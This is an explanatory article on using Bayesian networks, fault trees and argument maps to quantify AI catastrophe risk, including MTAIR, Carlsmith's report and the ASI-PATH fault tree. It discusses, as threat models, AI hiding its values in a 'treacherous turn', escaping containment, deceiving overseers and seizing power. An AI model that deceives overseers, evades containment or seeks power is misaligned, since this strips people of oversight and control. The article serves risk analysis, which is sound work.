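# Bayesian networks and quantitative argument maps of transformative AI risk

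## What a Bayesian network is and how it can hold an argument about AI risk

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain propositions or quantities, connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each node has a set of probabilities that depend on the states of the nodes pointing to it, and from these one can compute a probability for anything in the diagram. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the name in 1985, and people have since built Bayesian networks for medical diagnosis, fault detection, actuarial work and intelligence analysis. More recently, a smaller group of researchers has tried to use them to represent the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, which is harder to model.

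That case involves several disputes. People disagree about timelines (when AI will reach roughly human level across most work), takeoff (the transition from that level to far more capable systems, which could be fast or slow), alignment (whether AI systems will pursue what their builders intend) and governance (how states and companies will respond). The answers affect one another. For instance, a fast takeoff leaves researchers less time to notice and repair mistakes and governments less time to react. Yet the arguments are scattered across books, papers and blog posts, many of which examine one step and assume the rest. When one author puts the chance of disaster at 5% and another at 50%, a reader often cannot tell whether they disagree about engineering, politics or dates.

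David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduced a project to map the hypotheses and cruxes in the debate, and then to turn the map into software that accepts probabilities. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main issue. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers the paths to human-level AI, the speed of later progress, the effect of safety research and the ways in which control might fail. Its stated purpose is to improve discussion through one coherent presentation. A typical thread in the map starts with whether human-level AI would act as an agent with goals. The answer affects whether such a system would try to improve itself, which affects the chance of a very fast takeoff and, in turn, the chance of catastrophe. Two people can argue for a long time about the chance of catastrophe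 without noticing that they disagree about whether the AI would be an agent.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, credits Bayesian networks with making the conditional structure of an AI risk scenario explicit and letting estimates shift in an orderly way as test results or incidents come in. It also notes that large networks require heavy computation and that well-calibrated numbers are hard to get from experts. The paper finds no consensus yet on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

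### Parents, tables and factorisation

The formal definition starts from an ordinary fact about probability. Write P(X | Y) for the probability of X given that Y holds. For any list of uncertain variables X1 to Xn, in any order, the probability of a complete state of affairs is a product in which each variable is conditional on all those before it:

P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1) × P(X2 | X1) × … × P(Xn | X1, …, Xn−1)

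Nothing has been assumed so far, and nothing gained. The gain comes from noticing that many of the earlier variables make no difference to a later one once a few others are known. The computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in the textbook section *Belief Networks*, define the parents of a variable as a smallest set of its predecessors that makes the remaining predecessors irrelevant to it. An arrow then runs from each parent to the variable, and the long product shrinks to the factorisation that characterises a Bayesian network:

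P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

Parents always come earlier in the order, so the network cannot contain a loop. The designer chooses the order, and a poor choice produces more arrows than a good one.

Each factor in the product is a conditional probability table, which has one row of probabilities for each combination of the states of the node's parents. A yes-or-no node needs only one number per row, because the probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes". Each added yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows, so builders try to give each node few parents.

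Three small patterns explain most of how such a graph behaves. In a chain, X → Y → Z, learning X changes the probability of Z only through Y, so once Y is known, X provides no further information about Z. In a common cause, X ← Y → Z, X and Z are correlated because both depend on Y, and this correlation also disappears once Y is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* describes Y in both patterns as "screening off" one neighbour from the other. In a common effect, X → Y ← Z, by contrast, X and Z start out unrelated and become related once Y is known.

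This last pattern, usually called explaining away, surprises most people. In Poole and Mackworth's example, a fire alarm may sound because of a fire (prior probability 1%) or because someone has tampered with it (2%). When it sounds, people tend to leave the building, and a colleague who is not wholly reliable reports whether they are leaving. A report of people leaving raises the probability of fire to 23% and of tampering to 40%. If somebody then sees smoke, the probability of fire rises to 96%. The probability of tampering falls below 3%, even though smoke has no connection with tampering, because the fire already accounts for the report.

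### A worked example

A toy network with four yes-or-no nodes can illustrate all of this for AI risk. Its numbers are invented. F means that takeoff is fast, A that researchers solve alignment in time, G that governments and companies respond effectively, and C that a catastrophe occurs. F is a parent of both A and G, which are the parents of C. So F, A and C form a chain, F is a common cause of A and G, and C is their common effect.

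Suppose P(F) = 0.3, alignment succeeds with probability 0.4 in a fast takeoff and 0.7 otherwise, and governance succeeds with probability 0.2 in a fast takeoff and 0.6 otherwise. The table below multiplies out the four combinations of A and G for each kind of takeoff, and its last column gives the rest of the input.

| What succeeds | Probability given fast takeoff | Probability given no fast takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
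|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and governance | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Alignment only | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Governance only | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the fast-takeoff column by the last column, row by row, and adding up gives P(C | F) = 0.0008 + 0.016 + 0.024 + 0.288 = 0.3288, or 32.9%. The other column gives 0.0042 + 0.014 + 0.036 + 0.072 = 0.1262, or 12.6%. Weighting the two by the chance of each kind of takeoff gives the overall figure:

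P(C) = 0.3 × 0.3288 + 0.7 × 0.1262 = 0.187

So the chance of catastrophe in this invented world is 18.7%.

Leaving out the graph's shared cause changes the result by less than a percentage point. Treating the overall chances of solving alignment (61%) and of effective governance (48%) as independent gives 17.8%. The difference is small because the shared cause raises the chance that both safeguards fail, from 20.3% to 22.8%, but raises the chance that both succeed by the same amount, and the two changes partly cancel. With other numbers, the difference could be much larger. If two safeguards each failed once in a hundred cases, both would fail once in ten thousand cases if they were independent, but once in a hundred if every failure came from a shared cause that disabled both.

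The two versions differ much more once there is new evidence. If researchers establish that takeoff will be fast, the network's probability of catastrophe rises from 18.7% to 32.9%. If they establish that it won't be, the probability falls to 12.6%. The version with two independent safeguards stays at 17.8% either way because it doesn't include takeoff speed. Evidence about an effect also changes the probabilities of its causes, against the direction of the arrows. If the governance response has visibly failed, the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 30% to 46%, because governance tends to fail in fast takeoffs. The higher chance of a fast takeoff in turn lowers the probability that alignment succeeds from 61% to 56%. The probability of catastrophe rises to 29%, compared with 26% in the independent version.

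People can also use the network to find the source of a disagreement. Suppose two people accept every number above except the probability of a fast takeoff, which one puts at 10% and the other at 70%. Their probabilities of catastrophe are then 14.6% and 26.8%. Takeoff speed is a crux between them that accounts for the gap of about twelve percentage points, so they can stop arguing about alignment. If their answers still differed after they agreed on takeoff, some other table entry would be responsible, and they could find it by swapping entries one at a time.

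The example needs 9 input numbers: one for F, two each for A and G, and four for C. A full joint distribution over four yes-or-no variables needs 15, one for each of the 16 possible worlds except the last, whose probability is fixed because they must all sum to 1. The reduction is far greater in a bigger model. A full joint distribution over ten yes-or-no nodes needs 1,023 numbers, but a Bayesian network needs at most 80 if no node has more than three parents.

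The network needs fewer numbers because it makes assumptions, and each missing arrow is one. The missing arrow between A and G means that success in alignment makes effective governance neither easier nor harder once the speed of takeoff is known. One can doubt this, because a government that forces companies to slow down also gives alignment researchers more time. The missing arrow from F to C means that a fast takeoff does harm only through its effects on alignment and governance. Adding both arrows would bring the count back to 15. Anyone who reads the graph can see that an arrow is missing and object, whereas an unstated assumption in an essay can go unnoticed for years.

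Poole and Mackworth ask that every variable satisfy a clarity principle, under which an all-knowing observer could determine its value. "Alignment solved in time" does not meet that standard because it doesn't specify which systems it covers, how reliable the solution must be, or what it must be in time for. Two experts who both write 0.4 in the table may therefore be answering different questions, and the network will still compute a result from their answers.

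Each table entry in a plain Bayesian network is a single number, such as 0.6, which doesn't show how sure anyone is of it. Meyer's thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, part of a project to build networks from AI risk texts automatically, praises Bayesian networks for making every parameter a distribution and never a point estimate, but this doesn't apply to the plain form. A modeller who doubts the 0.6 has to add a distribution over it to represent this second-order uncertainty. If the doubts about different entries are unrelated, the headline figure is the same as if each entry were set to its average, but the modeller also gets a spread around it.

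### Argument maps, fault trees and influence diagrams

Several other kinds of diagram look like Bayesian networks and appear in the same literature, sometimes in the same project. One is the argument map, which shows which claims support or attack others, with or without numbers. Its arrows mean "is a reason for" or "is a reason against", whereas an arrow in a Bayesian network may mean "causes" or only "is evidence about". A map of the toy example might include the claim that a serious early accident would frighten governments into acting, as support for G, and the reply that governments ignored earlier accidents, as an attack on that claim. Two claims may attack each other, which a Bayesian network cannot show directly because it has no loops, and nobody has to decide how strong the attacks are. To turn the map into a network, a modeller must turn claims into nodes with definite states and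 replace the relations of support and attack with tables of probabilities. Meyer treats argument mapping as the middle step between prose and a formal model, when an analyst writes down the core claims, the unstated premises and the places where an author expresses doubt.

Engineers have two older tools, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree begins with an undesired top event, such as damage to a reactor core, and breaks it down into the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it, joined by AND and OR gates. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each point where a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. In the toy example, a fault tree for C would join "alignment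 fails" and "governance fails" with an AND gate. An AND gate is a conditional probability table containing only zeros and ones, so one can redraw a fault tree as a Bayesian network. But one cannot redraw the toy network as that fault tree, because catastrophe has a 60% chance when both safeguards fail and a 20% chance when only alignment does. The simplest fault trees also treat the basic failures as independent, so they leave out F's influence on both. Jackson and colleagues see a deeper obstacle: both methods depend on analysts being able to list in advance the ways a system can fail. That works for reactors but much less well for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings.

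An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two further kinds of node, one for decisions and one for the value of outcomes. Suppose a funder can pay either for governance preparations that would raise the chance of an effective response in a fast takeoff from 0.2 to 0.4, or for alignment research that would raise the chance of solving alignment in a fast takeoff from 0.4 to 0.6. With this choice as the decision node and catastrophe as the outcome to avoid, the diagram gives a 17.2% chance of catastrophe for the first option and 15.8% for the second. If both cost the same, alignment research is the better choice on these numbers. The comparison holds only if the arrows leading out of the decision node represent causal effects, because the funder is intervening rather than observing.

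### Carlsmith's argument

The argument that modellers have most often turned into a graph is from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns "APS systems", which are AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning (making and carrying out plans towards objectives) and strategic awareness (understanding what gaining power over people would achieve). The argument has six premises about the years up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before, and Carlsmith gives each a rough probability. The premises are that it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%); that there will be strong incentives to do so (80%); that it will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%); that some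 deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion (65%); that this will scale up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%); and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

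Carlsmith's argument attracted modellers because it states both its probabilities and the order in which its premises depend on one another. But a Bayesian network can need more than his six conditional probabilities. If each premise depends on all the earlier ones, they are all its parents in the network, and the six probability tables have 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rows, 63 in total. Carlsmith filled in one row per table, the one in which all the earlier premises are true. Those six rows are enough to compute the probability of his scenario, which is a single path through an event tree.

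Carlsmith points out that his figure is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, since such a catastrophe could happen when a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but calls the adjustment unprincipled. Anyone who converts the argument into a full network must fill in the rows where a premise is false, either with zeros, which reproduces the lower bound, or with numbers that Carlsmith never gave.

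A network can also show influences that a list of premises leaves implicit in the probabilities. Carlsmith's discussion of the later premises relies on the speed of takeoff and on warning shots, which are early, smaller failures that might prompt people to act. A modeller could draw takeoff speed as a node with arrows into both the fourth and the fifth premise, where it would play the same role as F in the toy example. Without such a node, whoever estimates the fifth probability has to imagine a world in which the first four premises are true and work out what that implies about the speed of takeoff. Carlsmith warns that people may do this badly and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

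## Diagrams drawn from the published arguments

Five years before Carlsmith's report, the risk analysts Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a similar argument as a fault tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They took the structure of their model, ASI-PATH, from published work, much of it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Each node is either true or false. They gave no probabilities because they thought rigorous estimates would need much more research.

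ASI-PATH covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own software or hardware. The seed AI produces a series of increasingly intelligent successors, ending in a superintelligence that far exceeds humans in every respect. The superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take over the world, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

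### The ASI-PATH fault tree

The top event is the catastrophe. An AND gate below it requires that the superintelligence both gain a decisive strategic advantage and act unsafely. Each of these two conditions has its own AND gate with three further conditions. The AI gains the advantage only if superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody builds a seed AI, and containment fails. It acts unsafely only if human attempts to make its goals safe fail, it doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. All six of these further conditions are necessary, so someone who firmly rejects one can accept the other five and still not expect this catastrophe.

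Most of the gates lower in the diagram are ORs, because most conditions can come about in several ways. A seed AI could have a new design, such as a system with human-level general intelligence or a narrower specialist in coding and AI research. It could also be a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a human brain. That route has an AND gate, because engineers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model.

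Containment includes limits on takeoff and restraints on the finished superintelligence. The limits can fail in a fast or a slow takeoff, and the restraints fail if developers use none or if the AI escapes. Barrett and Baum don't make clear whether containment fails when either safeguard fails (an OR gate) or only when both do (an AND gate). They connect the two failures with "or" in one sentence, but in the next they write that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains the result. Their definition of containment favours AND, since either safeguard would be enough. If each safeguard failed half the time, independently of the other, containment would fail 25% of the time with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

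The branch on safe goals is the most tentative, and Barrett and Baum draw it in two ways. The first version sorts human attempts to make the AI's goals safe by school of thought. One node covers attempts to prove mathematically before launch that the goals are safe, another covers attempts to train the goals during a slow takeoff, and a third covers everything else. Each kind of attempt can fail in five ways, such as a mistaken theory or a coding error, and each failure can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 30 bottom nodes. The second version sorts attempts by safety measure. Developers can build four kinds into the seed AI before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and anything else. The gates in this version are labeled "AND/OR?" because it is unclear whether developers would need only one measure or all of them.

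That label covers a wide range of probabilities. If each of the four measures failed half the time, independently, the chance of overall failure would be 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest computing the model for every combination of gates, perhaps assigning each combination a probability, an early proposal for handling structural uncertainty.

They then add five interventions as decision nodes, a node type taken from influence diagrams. Review boards for risky research have arrows to the ways of building a seed AI and to the node for developers who use no restraints. Enhancing human abilities affects only slow takeoffs, because even enhanced humans couldn't keep up with a fast one. Confinement (restrictions built into the AI) and enforcement by other AIs both affect the chance of escape, and encouraging safety research affects all 30 ways of failing to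 make goals safe. Each arrow goes to a bottom node rather than to the heading above it, because an intervention may work better on some nodes than on others. For example, a review board might stop a large project to imitate the brain but miss an AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

The tree leaves out some connections that its builders describe in the text. They write that an earlier seed AI might take off more slowly and so be easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe. The date of the first seed AI therefore affects both halves of the tree, but it has no node. Takeoff speed appears only under containment, but it also affects goal safety, because an AI's goals can be trained during takeoff only if takeoff is slow. The date and takeoff speed are both common causes, like F in the toy example.

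ASI-PATH also has no branch for people misusing AI or slowly ceding control to systems that never improve themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps step-by-step pathways for six risks, including cyber offence, geopolitical risk and gradual loss of control. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, but Carlsmith thinks permanent disempowerment almost certainly would be one. The final nodes of the two arguments therefore represent different outcomes, and their probabilities would not be directly comparable.

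### Bostrom and Goertzel on the same tree

A year later, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) identified three disagreements between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's book, and assigned each to a node at the top of the tree.

The first is about whether people could tell that an AI has bad values. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI of middling intelligence hides its real values and acts on them once it is too strong to stop. Goertzel thinks this deception would be too complicated for an AI less intelligent than the people watching it, so it would reveal its values before it became that strong. An AI is easier to contain if people spot the problem while it is still weak.

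The second disagreement is about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, is much easier to build in than anything like human values. Goertzel accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but points out that AI systems are getting better at learning complicated things. The third disagreement is about whether an AI that starts with bad values would end up with better ones. Bostrom expects it to protect its existing goals, since a future self with different goals would not pursue its current ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, though he concedes that these could permit things people now find abhorrent.

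Baum and colleagues chose all the numbers in the table below. The probabilities are their reading of what each man's position implies, and the weights are their judgement of who is more likely to be right.

| Node | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Humans fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
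| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience and multiplied the probabilities. Bostrom's column gives a 51% chance of catastrophe and Goertzel's gives 10%. Averaging the two views at each node with the weights shown gives 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 25%, and equal weights give 26%. These two averages are close by coincidence, because Baum and colleagues' weights favor Goertzel on the first two questions and Bostrom on the third, and the effects nearly cancel.

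Replacing Goertzel's numbers with Bostrom's one at a time shows where the gap comes from. Goertzel's result is 10%. Bostrom's number for containment raises it only to 12%, his number for the AI's own goals raises it to 19%, and his number for human attempts raises it to 22.5%. The treacherous turn therefore contributes least, because Baum and colleagues judged that evaluating an AI's values is a small part of containing it and so put the two men only ten percentage points apart on containment. Someone who thought containment depended mainly on detecting deception would put them much further apart.

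Averaging the two views separately at each node also assumes that the three disagreements are unrelated, so Bostrom being right about one makes him no more likely to be right about the others. If instead one of the two men is right about all three, and each is equally likely to be, the answer is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31% rather than 26%.

Baum and colleagues have low confidence in their figures. They think 25% is probably too high, because nobody can be sure that a seed AI will ever exist. They also think both men could be wrong, in which case the probability could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They gave the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people by lying. That evidence concerns one generation of systems, so the weight needs revisiting as the systems change.

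Baum and colleagues consider the details more informative than the totals, and their discussion of confinement supports this. Isolating an AI makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also stop the AI from learning human values by observing people. Bostrom favours strict isolation, whereas Goertzel favours an open project with a lot of human contact. Baum and colleagues do not estimate the size of either effect, but each man's preference could follow from the numbers they use for his beliefs. On Bostrom's numbers, attempts to make the goals safe already fail 90% of the time, so isolation can't make them fail much more often. Any confinement that cut the chance of containment failure from 60% to below 54% would reduce the total risk, even if it made every such attempt fail. On Goertzel's numbers, these attempts fail only 40% of the time, so isolation could do far more damage. If it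 raised that figure to 100%, the chance of containment failure would have to fall from 50% to below 20% to compensate.

### Cottier and Shah's map of hypotheses

ASI-PATH has a single decision node for encouraging safety research, which is little help to a researcher choosing between research programmes. A blogger complained in *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* that most research agendas list tractable problems without justifying why those problems matter more than others. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) had already partly addressed this gap with a map connecting research approaches to the disputed claims behind them.

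The main nodes are hypotheses phrased as questions, fifteen of which Cottier and Shah discuss in the accompanying text. Other boxes stand for arguments, scenarios, problems and research approaches. Arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" lead out of the hypotheses, some with a short reason. "Defer" is for people who think a question is too unclear to answer yet. The diagram is an argument map because its arrows show that one idea is evidence for another or is more loosely related to it.

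One path begins with the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. AGI here means a system at least as good as any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Someone might answer yes because agents would be more efficient, or because an agent could develop by accident inside a system built for something else. The next question is whether a catastrophic failure would be extremely hard to notice or foresee. It might be, because a goal-directed system could deceive its overseers or get around each safeguard by the nearest route that nobody had blocked. Answering yes to both questions leads to the approach labelled "(Near) proof-level assurance of alignment", under which developers should have something close to a mathematical proof that such a system is aligned before they rely on it. Cottier and Shah associate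 this line of thought mainly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley.

Someone who answers no to the first question may expect a collection of specialised AI services instead, and has less reason to fear hidden failures. They can favour another approach on the map, using feedback to correct mistakes along the way. To do so, they must also reject the separate hypothesis that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, because a jump would leave little time for correction.

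The map shows what an agenda depends on. The hypothesis about agents supports both the fear of a superintelligence that resists correction and the demand for near-proof, so doubts about it weaken both. People choose foundational research, which tries to clear up basic confusions about intelligence, for two separate reasons. Some doubt that current machine learning will reach human level. Others think it might, but that alignment needs deeper insights anyway. Convincing everyone that current machine learning will reach human level would therefore address only the first group's reason.

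Readers also pointed out gaps in the map. One noticed that it left out timelines, which matter because a researcher who expects AGI soon may have no time for foundational work. The same reader suggested adding whether AI developers will be careful by default, since correcting mistakes along the way requires somebody willing to correct them. In 2021, another reader asked why there was no arrow from AI services to the feedback approach, since better tools would presumably help people correct mistakes.

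That question shows a difference between the map and a Bayesian network, where every missing arrow is an assumption. In reply to an earlier comment, one of the map's two creators had explained that a suggested link was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow on the map may therefore mean a weak link, an oversight or no link at all, and anyone who converts the map into a Bayesian network has to decide which it is for each missing arrow. The 2021 commenter had begun to rebuild the map in belief-network software to add numbers, and the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* used the map as the starting point for a much larger model.

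Anyone drawing such a diagram also has to decide when two authors are making the same claim. The spreadsheet in AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* matches claims from different writers, with a warning that the matched claims are closely related rather than identical. Some of the claims are steps in an argument, while others are items in a list of problems. Combining them in a single box can hide the kind of disagreement that a map of cruxes is supposed to reveal.

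Without numbers, neither diagram shows how much a link matters. Cottier and Shah's map shows that the case for near-proof gets weaker if a reader stops believing in agent-like AGI, but not by how much. The ASI-PATH tree looks the same whether the chance that somebody builds a seed AI is 100% or 10%, although the lower figure would cut Baum and colleagues' 25% to 2.5%.

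## The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project

Ben Cottier, one of the two people behind the 2019 map, later joined the larger group that built on it. The group first called its work "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" and then renamed it Modeling Transformative AI Risk, or MTAIR. Its leaders were Manheim, Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory funded the project for one year, while members from outside the laboratory volunteered. Later support came mainly from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, and from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy.

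Manheim published the first of eight posts about the model on 28 July 2021. Team members wrote up the parts they had worked on and asked readers for criticism, which they regarded as one way of consulting experts. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022. The team took most of the model's structure from published arguments and its own understanding of them, and outside researchers commented on drafts.

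Almost everything the team published in 2021 and 2022 belongs to the project's first phase, drawing the map. In the second phase, the model would compute, for example, the probability that a given catastrophe happens or that a given safety approach prevents it.

### How to read the model

The team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing decision models and computing results from them. An oval or rounded box with a thin outline is a variable node, which stands for a hypothesis, a crux or a quantity such as the cost of computing power. A box with a thick outline is a module, which opens to show its own diagram. Small squares stand for AND, OR and NOT.

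Many claims matter in more than one module, so the team often used alias nodes. An alias is a copy of a node from elsewhere in the model, and Analytica prints its name in italics. Analytica sometimes draws a two-headed arrow between modules that share an alias, which is confusing because the influence runs in only one direction and the graph has no loops.

As in other Bayesian networks, an arrow can represent evidence rather than a cause. For example, some people take the small size of the human genome as evidence that the brain has a simple design, and therefore that engineers will find intelligence easy to improve. The model has arrows for that inference, although the size of the genome does not affect what engineers can do.

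This convention suits a map of arguments, but it creates a problem when the model is used to make decisions. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, an undated case study from the software's maker, describes a node at the top of the overview diagram that represents the choice of which research to fund. As in any influence diagram, the arrows leading from that node to the catastrophes must be causal, so anyone using the model to allocate funding would have to check which arrows are causal.

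### Analogies and priors about intelligence

The first module is about how hard it is to make an intelligent system slightly more intelligent. Nobody can observe this for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defines as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do. The team therefore draws evidence from five other areas: human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI and the human brain.

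The evidence from evolution depends on how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence. Human ancestors became more intelligent much faster than earlier primates had. If selection for intelligence was no stronger than before, evolution apparently didn't face harder problems as it approached the human level. If selection had become much stronger, the problems could have been getting harder despite the rapid rise. The economist Robin Hanson argues that sudden leaps in machine learning would show up as a few papers with a hugely disproportionate share of citations. If citations are no more concentrated than in other fields, that is evidence against easy improvement.

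A naive Bayes classifier combines these clues. It starts with a prior probability that improvements are easy and adjusts it according to how much more likely each clue would be if improvements were easy than if they were hard. This separates a claim's truth from its relevance. For example, a neuroscientist may be able to judge whether the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has a uniform structure without knowing what that implies for AI.

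Suppose, using invented numbers, that improvements are equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the neocortex has a 60% chance of being uniform if they are easy and a 30% chance if they are hard. Learning that the neocortex is uniform raises the probability of easy improvements from 50% to 67%, and learning that it isn't lowers that probability to 36%. Someone who is 80% sure that the neocortex is uniform should therefore put the probability of easy improvements at about 61%.

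The classifier is "naive" because it treats the clues as unrelated once one knows whether improvements are easy. If a second clue has the same two probabilities and is also true, the classifier's estimate rises to 80%. But the second clue might be that the genome suggests a simple brain, and a uniform neocortex could be a sign of the same simplicity. The right answer would then be closer to 67%, because the classifier has counted much of the evidence twice.

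The module has four outputs, which all feed into the modules on HLMI and takeoff. The first two are whether improvements are hard around the level of HLMI and whether they get rapidly harder beyond it. The third is whether intelligence has an upper limit not far above the human level. The fourth is whether progress depends mainly on how intelligent existing systems are or on something outside them. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks it depends mainly on something outside them, since even a very intelligent system would have to wait for results from the physical world.

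One reader objected that a node for the claim that machine learning "exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements" could refer either to the methods of 2021 or to the methods that eventually produce HLMI. Someone who thinks a decisive insight is still missing would reject the claim about current methods, yet expect very rapid progress once somebody finds that insight. Their "no" at this node would push the model towards a slow takeoff, the opposite of what they expect. A member of the team mostly agreed and replied that a later module covers the single big breakthrough. The team had avoided naming the node after such a breakthrough because some people expect a minor adjustment, such as a change to a training setting, to have the same effect.

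### Paths to high-level machine intelligence

The next part of the model estimates when HLMI will arrive and what kind of system it will be. It starts with the computing power available to a project in a given year, which equals the project's budget divided by the price of computing. The price falls until the current way of making chips reaches its limits, then falls at a new and uncertain rate until that progress stops too. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021 and rises with recent trends at first, then with the world economy. A large government project would raise it to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, in line with the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project.

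The model then considers seven routes to HLMI:

- evolving it in simulation
- extending current deep learning
- combining deep learning with older symbolic methods, which use explicit rules
- applying insights from cognitive science
- emulating a whole brain
- using brain-like components in a new arrangement
- some method that nobody has proposed yet

Most of these routes need both enough hardware and the right software or data. HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds.

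The team points out that this arrangement introduces two errors. Suppose the true date for each of two routes is 2050 and each estimate is equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late. The earlier of the two estimates will be 2040 three times out of four, so the model's date for HLMI will average 2045. Within a route, the error goes the other way. Hardware and software must both be ready, so the model uses the later date, which would average 2055 with the same numbers. The team doesn't know which error is larger and corrects for neither.

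For deep learning, the hardware requirement is a weighted average of five "anchors", or rough guesses at the computation needed to train an HLMI. Four of them come from a draft report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The human lifetime anchor takes the computation a brain performs from birth to age 18 and multiplies it by a factor for the head start that evolution gives a newborn. The evolutionary anchor is based on the computation that all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Deep learning also needs suitable training data, which would be harder to get if very few environments lead to general intelligence, a possibility the team calls the hard paths hypothesis.

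Familiar opinions about HLMI can be expressed as positions on these nodes. Someone who expects deep learning to reach HLMI soon after computers match the brain puts a high weight on the lifetime anchor and rejects the hard paths hypothesis. Someone who thinks deep learning will never reach HLMI may accept that hypothesis, or may prefer the evolutionary anchor and add a large penalty because current training methods could get stuck where evolution did not. Two sceptics could therefore reach the same conclusion but disagree about what evidence would change their minds.

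A reader argued that the evolutionary anchor might be far too high. Several species might have reached human-level intelligence and died out without leaving any technology, perhaps because they had no hands. If so, intelligence evolves more easily than its single known appearance suggests. A member of the team answered that intelligence, dexterity and language probably evolve together because each makes the others more useful, and that it would take ten or more such species, not closely related, to reduce the estimate by a factor of ten.

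The same reader proposed another route, in which engineers record human brain activity and train a neural network to imitate it. The reply was that this technically belongs under "other methods", but the model does not handle approaches between two routes well. The model's treatment of several listed routes is also thin. The team did not know how to model software progress for hybrid systems or the cognitive-science approach, so it assumed that both are easier if intelligence in general is easy to improve.

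### Forecasts from past developments

Besides the seven routes, the model has two ways of forecasting HLMI without considering how anyone would build it. One extrapolates from the rate at which AI automates work and from progress in subfields of AI. The other, for which the team gave a numerical example, compares HLMI with past developments.

Its example uses three ambitious scientific projects. Nuclear energy and the internet succeeded, and a cure for cancer has not. Together people pursued them for about 88 years, so there were two successes in 88 years, or about 2.3% a year. The longer a project goes on without succeeding, the harder it probably is, so the chance should fall with time. The team uses the formula

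P = 1 / (Y + m)

where Y is the number of years of failure so far. The constant m is chosen so that, at the start, success is as likely as not within the time the base rate implies, here about 44 years. Counting from 1956, when AI became a research field, gives Y = 66 for 2022 and a probability of 1/110, or 0.9%, for that year. A second comparison, with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, gives about 0.3%.

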